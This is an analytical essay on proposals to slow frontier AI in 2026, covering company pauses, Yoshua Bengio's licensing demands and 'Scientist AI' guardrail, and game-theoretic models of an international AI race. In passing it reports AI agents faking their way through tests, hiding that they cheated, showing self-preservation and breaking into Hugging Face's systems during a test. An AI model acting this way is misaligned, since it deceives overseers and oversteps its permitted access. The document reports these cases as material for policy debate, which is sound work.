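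Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", though they think safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop their products could also use those talks to discuss prices and customers.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Several executives had praised the essay, but that is weak evidence of an agreement, and the new models that followed in November will make it harder to show that customers lost anything. Even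 so, such a prompt lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with each other.

Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier company by law, since none of them would then need to agree on anything with a competitor.

### What the companies did

By early December 2026, companies had held back some models and Anthropic had postponed a training run, but overall progress in frontier AI showed no sign of slowing.

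In the month of Amodei's first essay, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a sacrifice for a company under commercial pressure, but the delay was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

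The US government caused the longest interruption Parekh mentions. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, these actions kept models from customers, which is different from stopping a company from developing the next one.

The best available measure of the underlying speed of AI progress comes from OpenAI's own records. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This shows how fast OpenAI's base models were improving when its chief executive agreed that the industry should slow down. The figures cover only one company, and most of the period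 came before the September promises, so they cannot show whether the promises had any effect.

Anthropic took its most concrete steps on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. These included its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had also put off pre-training its next model until at least January so that it had time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to safety and security work, and that over 100 more were moving. Amodei called these steps experiments and said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

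*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much the steps would delay more dangerous AI, and its numbers are much smaller. The table gives the median estimates, which Lifland stresses are very uncertain.

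| Measure | What can continue | Estimated delay to fully automated AI research | Estimated delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Safety and security work with the new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law | Other uses of the new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
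| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Research on better methods | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay matters a great deal to a company whose lead is a few months, but it delays the arrival of dangerous AI by less than that, presumably because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of 3 days is somewhat too low, but even several times that would be well short of six weeks. The estimate for the legal waiting period is generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

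Lifland, whose group publishes forecasts of AI progress, welcomed the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much harsher. After the first essay, he had compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrected the 50 to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

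How much 84 days matters depends on what people do with them. If Amodei is right that one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the risk, 12 weeks is a small but useful part of the time he wants. It makes hardly any difference if, as Lifland thinks, the work will take many years.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. It began three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so it is too early to know whether customers will wait longer than usual for the next model. The pause does not stop Anthropic from using a new model internally.

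Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, at a time when the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Parekh noted that the price was up about 8% in early trading. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but shareholders who expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of these steps would probably have sold.

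### What the public wants

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published an October 2026 survey of Americans under the headline *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The survey fits the Future of Life Institute's earlier poll on superintelligence, and is useful because it does not come from a group that campaigns for a ban.

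People who say in surveys that AI is developing too fast may want anything from a 14-day wait to a worldwide ban, and they may be more worried about jobs or schools than about loss of control. The surveys therefore give politicians some reason to think that slowing AI down would be popular, but they are poor evidence of support for Amodei's plan.

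## What does Yoshua Bengio want, and how has that position changed?

Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI developers show that a frontier model is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it, under rules that apply in every country. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for a six-month pause. His current demand has no end date and could stop much more work than the pause, depending on what regulators accept as proof.

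Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), he is the most cited scientist alive. His standing is a good reason to hear his argument, but it doesn't prove him right, since LeCun shared the prize and does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks.

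### The advocate and the chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and people can easily mistake his opinions for its findings. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but Bengio and his colleagues had full control over the content. The report sets out the evidence and leaves policy to governments. When Transformer interviewed Bengio about the 2026 edition, it marked which answers he gave as chair and which as a researcher. He was speaking as a researcher when he said that an international agreement is in every country's interest.

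The report's evidence supports one of Bengio's premises. Its contributors found that testing before deployment is getting harder because models increasingly detect when someone is studying them. This is a reason to distrust a company's own tests, but one could accept it and still prefer better tests or stricter liability to a licensing system. A chair with strong views might influence which evidence gets attention, though the number of contributors and a panel nominated by many governments make that harder.

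### From the pause letter to LawZero

Bengio explained his signature in an April 2023 blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but AI had advanced faster than he expected, and ChatGPT had made companies compete much harder. He called the hope of persuading them to slow down "slim". He suspected that many people in the companies wanted regulation, because less cautious firms could now get ahead by cutting back on safety.

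Bengio wanted some AI development to continue, with more public money for AI in health care and climate research. He thought people were much less likely to misuse these applications than a general system like GPT-4. He admitted that a six-month pause might be too short, but compared it to steps against climate change, which can each reduce the damage even though none is enough alone.

At the time, Bengio worried more that people would do harm with tools like GPT-4, out of malice or ignorance, than that humans would lose control of AI. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also gave a lot of weight to existing harms, such as discrimination and armed drones, and distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the far future should count very heavily in today's decisions. On this point he was closer to Gebru and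 Bender, who attacked the letter, than one might expect of someone who signed it.

He also hoped for treaties, writing that countries had managed to regulate nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. By October 2026 he was drawing a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In an essay for Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

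In between, Bengio supported more modest laws. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in September 2024 he was one of about a dozen leading scientists who urged governments to regulate AI together. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, he considered transparency and liability the two main ways for governments to change the race. A Californian bill, SB 1047, included both. It would have made companies publish their safety plans and protected employees who reported problems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

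These measures avoid one weakness of the pause letter, because nobody has to decide whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4". They also leave each company to judge when a model is safe enough. Liability works poorly against the largest harms, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design. Fortune (2025) reported that donors including the Future of Life Institute had given it $30 million. Bengio said he created it because frontier models were showing signs of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation. By then he took loss of control much more seriously than he had in April 2023.

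That October he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which supports a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. One condition is scientific, and his own laboratory is trying to meet it. That month, Bengio and Stix (2025) also warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that AI that companies develop and use privately threatens society.

### How "Scientist AI" is supposed to work

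In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio blames much of AI models' bad behaviour on the way companies train them. He argues that in pre-training, a model learns to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, so it also picks up patterns of behaviour that serve those goals. In post-training, it learns whatever earns a reward, so if the people who rate its answers like flattery, it learns to flatter.

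A system trained in this way gets better at finding actions that achieve its goals. Staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings help with almost any goal, so a capable system may try to do both without being asked. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers change the principles of training.

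His alternative is "Scientist AI", a model that would estimate what is true without trying to please anyone or achieve anything. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the method in its interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). Developers would label the training data so that the model can tell "someone said this" apart from "this is true". The second label would cover things like mathematical proofs and scientific measurements. If many people in the data say that the Earth is flat, the model should conclude that they hold a false belief. When asked about a claim, it would give a probability and indicate how far to trust that number.

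Developers would first use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. Later, developers could turn the same predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal safely.

*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by January 2026 this work had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem, but now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. But when Transformer asked him a few weeks later whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transforms society, he answered, "I really don't know."

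Bengio's solution also gives good reasons for caution. His confidence in it rests mainly on mathematical proofs that he had not yet published when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in April. The proofs give conditions under which the probability that an AI does serious harm of its own accord is vanishingly small, but they do not cover people who use it to do harm. LawZero can test the idea cheaply by adjusting existing models, but those models would not have the mathematical guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and think it may come too late to matter.

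Money is another obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, while a Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions. In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). That is a large increase for LawZero but far short of the cost of a frontier model. Scientist AI is a promising research programme, but a regulator could not yet require companies to use it.

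### What 2026 changed

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small group of American firms so that they could repair their systems first. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bengio's objection that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, clearer duties on companies to avoid harming other countries' infrastructure, and an agreement that included China.

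Bengio's complaint was about who decides, not about speed. He asked what would happen to the companies and countries without access, but giving them all access would have made it easier for criminals to get the model. An agency could weigh these risks and would have to answer to governments for its choice. A national agency might favour its own country's firms, as Anthropic did, which is presumably why Bengio said that oversight "has to be an international affair".

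In the same month he told 80,000 Hours that people using AI to seize power had become a more likely catastrophe than loss of control. A small group with superintelligence could watch everyone, shape public opinion and build weapons that no opponent could match. He ranked loss of control lower because he could now see a way to prevent it. His most urgent request to companies was that they stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they cannot trust.

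The break-in at Hugging Face led Bengio to emphasize loss of control again. In September, he called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of loss of control in a TIME essay, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). He told AFP that the main threat was agents' ability to break through security barriers, RTL Today reported. This is consistent with what he said in April, because knowing a possible way to prevent loss of control helps little while the leading companies train their models differently.

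Over the autumn, Bengio became less confident that governments would act in time. In mid-September he was "more optimistic than many observers" because public opinion was moving, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). He thought governments were close to acting as quickly as they had in the pandemic. Three weeks later, in his Transformer essay, he wrote that he did not believe enough regulation would come in time. "We need to slow down", he wrote, and he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

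That last piece of advice could backfire, because if the most careful employees leave, those who remain may be less likely to object to a dangerous decision. Bengio acknowledged that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he argued that company safety work does too little to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to sell. He was also recruiting for LawZero, which gave him an interest in the matter, although he had made the same criticisms of the companies for years.

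In November he told an audience in Berlin that everyone had become "guinea pigs in an enormous experiment", according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. He contrasted AI companies, which do much of their own safety evaluation, with the aircraft, construction and drug industries, which have to satisfy independent evaluators.

### The speech to the Security Council

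Bengio set out his demands most fully when he addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. He published the text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

Bengio began with the recent incidents, including AI agents that altered their answers to hide that they had cheated. He said the companies admit that their products carry catastrophic risks, but offer no convincing technical solution and claim that a race forces them to continue. He acknowledged that many people suspect these warnings are marketing, and replied that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good answer about the incidents, but weaker support for his claim that the dangers are "imminent", because experts who agree about what the agents did still disagree about what will happen next.

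From there he moved to what governments should do.

| Demand | What it would involve | What Bengio left open |
|---|---|---|
| No company or country develops AI that could cause large-scale harm | A promise that covers states as well as companies | How large the harm must be, and whether safeguards count |
| Developers show that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy | Independent experts judge the evidence at both stages | Who appoints the experts, and what they accept as proof |
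| Companies report all security incidents | A common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system | Who receives the reports, and whether the public sees them |
| Frontier AI needs a licence | Official permission, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy | Which models need one, and who can withdraw it |
| Companies carry liability insurance | An insurer studies the risk and charges more for dangerous work | How much cover, and who pays for anything beyond it |
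| International agreements guarantee that AI is safe by design | Countries adopt the same duties | Who must join, and how anyone checks |

Many of these gaps are reasonable in a short speech to diplomats. The most important one is the unclear meaning of "could" in the first demand. If it refers to what a model is able to do, the companies have already broken the rule, because Mythos is clearly able to help someone cause large-scale harm. If it refers to what a model is likely to do with its safeguards in place, compliance depends on how well the safeguards work, and the experts in the second demand would have to judge that.

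The second demand is the most important part of the proposal because it shifts the burden of proof to the company. At present a company can normally train a model unless a government has a reason to stop it. Under Bengio's rule, the company could not begin until it had convinced the experts. The two arrangements give different results only when nobody knows whether a model is safe, which is the usual situation with frontier AI.

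### Can anyone show that a model is safe before training it?

Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer can only offer evidence about its plan, such as the size of the run, the data, the security of the building and the behaviour of smaller models trained in the same way. This evidence is useful, but a larger model can develop abilities that the smaller ones lacked.

Bengio himself has given some of the best reasons to doubt that developers could meet the burden. In July 2026 he told GZERO Media, which produces interviews on world politics, that AI developers train a system much as people raise a tiger cub, without knowing how it will turn out. He said that neither scientists nor companies know how to make sure an AI has the goals they ask for, and warned that a model can fake its way through a test.

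Faking matters because it can make even thousands of tests unreliable. To be 95% confident that a model would do something disastrous in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous situations, experts would, by a standard statistical rule, need it to pass about 3,000 realistic tests without failing once. A large company could run that many. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which isn't true if it recognises the tests and fakes its behaviour. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would also be much too high for a model running in millions of copies.

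Scientist AI is Bengio's answer to this problem. If his mathematics is right, developers could cite how they trained a model as well as its test results. They would still have to show that a real training run met the conditions in the proof, and nobody has done that at frontier scale. Bengio's rule would therefore also favour the kind of AI that his own laboratory, LawZero, is building. LawZero has no shareholders who would profit, but a regulator should still ask other experts whether the proofs are sound.

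On a more practical reading of "safe to train", experts could ask whether the training run itself is safe. Drug regulators do something similar when they let a company begin a small trial in people based on laboratory and animal studies, long before it can show that the drug is safe to sell. An AI developer would have to show that the model cannot reach the internet, that thieves cannot copy its weights, and that staff will stop the run if the model shows certain dangerous abilities. Companies could meet some version of this standard now. It would also address dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check made only before public release would have come too late. Bengio hasn't said whether this weaker standard would satisfy him.

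### When the burden of proof becomes a pause

Bengio did not ask the Security Council for a pause, but the rule he proposed would cause one if it covered the next generation of frontier models and set a standard that current methods cannot meet.

If experts accepted the kind of tests that companies already run, most models would probably pass, and the rule would pace development by adding some weeks or months of review. A staged system like the one for medicines would slow companies more, since they would have to study each model before training a larger one, but it would still let them advance. If experts required strong evidence that a model would never pursue dangerous goals of its own, no developer could get a licence for a more powerful model today, and frontier training would stop until someone could provide that evidence.

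Bengio's other statements point towards the strictest version. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. His position is strengthened by the way risks add up across models. If 30 models each carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. A regulator who expects many frontier models would therefore need to set the limit for each far below 1%.

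In his October essay he went further and wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". If that means zero risk, nobody could meet the standard. Even the proofs for Scientist AI would show only that the risk is very small, so Bengio presumably would tolerate some level of risk, and a licensing agency would need to know what it is. If that level is close to zero, his rule would amount to an open-ended moratorium on more powerful models trained by present methods.

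Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, this moratorium would end separately for each developer, when that developer found the necessary proof. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research, which a pause with a fixed end date does not give them. They would also have a reason to press the experts to accept weaker evidence, so the experts would need protection from the companies and from governments that want their own companies to win.

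### Is the race really a choice?

Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." But at a summit in Copenhagen, also in 2026, he said that racing is "a question of survival" for the companies and that any that don't do what the others do will disappear, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*.

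If a company that slows down will disappear, it has little real choice. The two statements are consistent if they describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can slow its own work but only a common rule can end the race. Bengio seems to mean this, since he told the Council "we shouldn't count on it" straight after saying "They can", and he said in Copenhagen that the only way out was to "make rules together".

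Countries face the same difficulty. In the speech, Bengio said that no member of the Council could contain the danger alone. In April he had estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones. If the United States stopped its companies, Chinese companies that kept up their pace would reach the American level about six months later. An American government could therefore choose to stop its companies, but acting alone it could gain only a limited amount of time.

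Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China. In his October essay he wrote that neither country and none of the companies are ready to build AI safely. This is a strong reply if the main danger is loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it cannot control, but it is weaker against the fear that a rival will control its AI and use it to dominate others. In April, Bengio himself considered that kind of danger more likely.

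Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a coalition of countries, democratic ones at first, should develop advanced AI together, promise never to use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He also wanted more research on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could sign treaties. Until verification methods exist, governments outside the coalition would have to trust its promise not to dominate them.

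### Would licensing help the largest companies?

A licence costs money because a company has to prepare evidence, answer the experts' questions and buy insurance, which is easier for a large firm. Companies that already sell powerful models would also keep their customers while newcomers waited for approval.

This effect may be small at the frontier, because the cost of chips already keeps nearly everyone out. A licence required only above a high compute threshold would spare universities and most start-ups. Bengio's 2023 argument about fair competition also applies here. Without rules, a careless company can overtake a careful one, and a licence would remove that advantage. But this would mainly help careful companies already in the race, and do little for those that want to join it.

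Insurance could be a bigger barrier. Private insurers are unlikely to cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt them, so governments might have to limit what companies owe. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but Congress has limited their total liability for an accident since 1957. A similar limit would make insurance affordable for smaller AI companies, but the public would bear the cost of the worst accidents, which concern Bengio most.

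The effect on open models is harder to avoid. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which gives users an alternative to buying access from a few large companies. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Under Bengio's burden of proof, a developer would have to show that such a model was safe even without its safeguards, and few powerful models would pass. Bengio has long supported open-source software and still sees democratic benefits in it, but he told Nolan that Chinese open models could become more dangerous than Mythos. Refusing to license such models might prevent attacks, but it would also leave people more dependent on the few companies that keep their models closed.

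Bengio has come closest to answering this objection when discussing the concentration of power. He told 80,000 Hours that no single company or government should control very powerful AI, because one bad leader could abuse it, and that a diverse coalition would be safer. He thought that countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. That seems unlikely in the next few years, given how much computing power the American companies already have. A coalition could limit the power of licensed companies without overtaking them, for example by making licences expire and by keeping company staff off the expert panels. Keeping staff off the panels is already relevant, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to set up their own standards body by September, as RTL Today reported.

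## Why would limits have to be international?

A country that restrains its own AI companies may bear all the disadvantages of doing so and still face much of the danger. The case for international limits has three premises: harm from frontier AI crosses borders, a state that restrains itself alone falls behind others, and development can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Few people who worry about AI catastrophes dispute that the harm would cross borders. An engineered virus would spread between countries, and AI agents that escaped their developer's control could attack computers anywhere. Other harms are more local. A biased hiring system, for example, mainly hurts people in the country where it is used, and national law can deal with it.

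The claim about losing ground is more contested. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China". Estimates differ on how soon China would catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think it might take about six months from the start of an American pause, which matches Bengio's estimate of China's lag. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses 12 months, a judgement taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Catching up may take longer than the lag because the follower has been learning from the leader, and once the leader stops there is less and less left to learn. Gan calculates that a country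 six months behind would need 12 months only if about 81% of its initial progress came from the leader's ideas, a share nobody has measured.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much a country would lose by falling behind on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. They doubt that the first country to build it could dominate all the others, and they reject the assumption that rivals are certain to race. If they are right, a country that falls behind for a while loses sales and influence but keeps its independence.

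The third premise is the weakest in the short run, because data centres are harder to move than a head office and frontier training still costs too much for most countries. But Scher and colleagues expect that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail, probably within a couple of years, if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Better algorithms make this more likely over time, since they let developers do more with the same chips.

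### A race between two states

A small example with invented numbers shows why states might race even if they would all prefer to stop. If two states both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. A catastrophe leaves everyone with 0.

Suppose a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3, and the probability rises to 0.5 when both race because each cuts corners to keep up. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, and its rival's is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The table shows these results, along with those for a lone racer whose risk is 0.5.

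| Risk from a lone racer | What a state does | Its expected result if the rival restrains itself | Its expected result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Restrains itself | 6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | Races | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Restrains itself | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Races | 5 | 2.5 |

At a risk of 0.3, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other stops, and 2.5 instead of 1.4 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2.5, although both could have had 6. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop needs enforcement, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

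At a risk of 0.5, a lone racer can expect only 5, so a state that trusts its rival to stop does better by stopping too. This is true at any risk above 0.4, the point where a lone racer can expect exactly 6, the same as if both stopped. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Each state mainly needs good evidence that the other has stopped. Bengio's claim that the race is a choice fits this case best, because only mistrust keeps the two sides racing.

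In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats on an agreement gets 7 instead of 6, a gain of 1. If the other side detects cheating with probability *d* and imposes a penalty of *F*, the state can't expect to gain by cheating when *d* × *F* is at least 1. The penalty must therefore be at least 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 5 if it is 20%.

The penalty could be that the other state starts racing again. A cheater who is caught in time would then get 2.5 instead of 7, a loss of 4.5, so a detection rate of about 22% would be enough to make cheating unattractive. Gan applies the same reasoning to a more detailed model and gets about 32%. A treaty might therefore deter cheating without near-perfect monitoring, but at a 32% detection rate, a government that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

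The threat to resume racing also has to be credible. It is credible in the example because the betrayed state prefers 2.5 to 1.4. But if the risk of a two-sided race rose above 72%, that state would do better not to resume, and the cheater would know it. Gan finds the same problem at the highest level of risk in the model, where the threat becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research have made a race less deadly.

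The example is simplified to two equally strong states that choose once and agree about the risk. Real governments can slow down partly, change course, and disagree about the danger. They also answer to voters and companies with aims of their own. Nobody knows the real payoffs or probabilities, so the example can show how the incentives work but not which of the two cases matches the real world.

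### What the formal models find

Researchers have modelled AI races since at least 2013, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams of varying skill compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. If skill and carelessness contribute equally to a team's speed, and every team considers losing as bad as disaster, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider losing only half as bad as disaster, the chance falls to zero.

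The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because weak teams and teams with a close rival cut more corners. This is a better argument against publishing who is ahead during a race than against inspections to check whether a rival has stopped, because every team in the model races and none can agree to stop.

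Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that for the bitterest rivals, losing is as bad as a disaster. In newer models, a disaster can be far worse than losing, even to a bitter enemy, which often changes the result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon compare what a country gains on average by speeding up alone with the harm to everyone from rushed AI. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and speeding up raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The gain is then 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. If the shared harm is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 2.4, mutual caution is stable.

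In a repeated version of the game, the countries keep choosing whether to cooperate until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats has more to lose. By that reasoning, the forecasts of imminent AGI that make an agreement seem urgent also make it harder to keep.

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of losing control of AI exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Here *k* is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. In the two-state example, a catastrophe is 6 points worse than mutual restraint and winning alone is 4 points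 better, so *k* is 1.5 and the threshold is 40%.

Roussel and colleagues add the case in which a state fears catastrophe so much that it would stop even if its rival didn't. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model of a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched enemies, racing is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, restraint is stable if both sides trust each other. Above that, each would stop whatever the other did. If one country is well ahead, the leader may prefer to stop while the weaker country gambles on overtaking it.

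They argue that the world is moving towards restraint because experts, voters and governments increasingly worry about losing control. The evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of open letters, polls and summits. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still care more about winning. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters and polls.

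*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this result follows directly from the model's definition of security, which leaves out catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who expect superintelligence to bring decisive military power should fear the race itself, since it could lead to war or loss of control. In their view, states face a problem of trust, as in the stag hunt.

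Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous leaders believe racing to be. If one government puts the risk from racing at 5% and another puts it at 50%, the more worried government may need only assurance that the other will comply, while the less worried one would still be tempted to cheat. An agreement between them would need enforcement, at least against the less worried government.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will be enough to stop a race. Once a race is under way and somebody is going to deploy a dangerous system, a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whoever deploys it, so its size does not affect either country's decision about whether to go first. With the payoffs from the two-state example and a 90% risk of catastrophe either way, the country that deploys has an expected payoff of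 1 and the other 0.2, so going first is still better. Tan therefore predicts that even a serious accident would not stop the race.

The result assumes that the two countries have no way to both stop, and an agreement would try to give them one. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work and suggests changing the payoffs instead. One remedy is to make developers put down a deposit that they lose if they deploy an uncertified system. Another is to guarantee the loser of the race a share of the winner's gains. For a very large catastrophe, that share has to approach half. A government that expects to win would find this hard to accept, but sharing the gains could still leave it better off than a race that both sides expect to end badly.

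### Other answers to a race

Instead of seeking an agreement, the leading country could build up a lead and use it to work on safety, pausing development for as long as it can without being overtaken. The great advantage is that this needs nobody else's consent. Gan's model suggests it could work surprisingly well, but only under a strong assumption.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish can end the danger from the other | Chance of catastrophe if the other's danger continues |
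|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The percentages come from a deliberately alarming scenario, so the comparisons between them matter more than the percentages themselves. If the first country to finish can somehow make the other's AI harmless, a one-year pause by the leader alone achieves nearly as much as a one-year pause by both, which leaves a 27% risk. An agreement then helps mainly by allowing the pause to last longer than a year. If the first country to finish cannot protect itself from the other's AI, a pause by the leader alone achieves very little.

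In the same model, a leader that slows down mainly near the end, when each step is most dangerous, can raise the global risk from 80% to 97%, because its rival catches up just as both have their most dangerous systems. A lead helps safety only if the government uses it to slow down, and a government that fears its rival will always be tempted to keep the lead.

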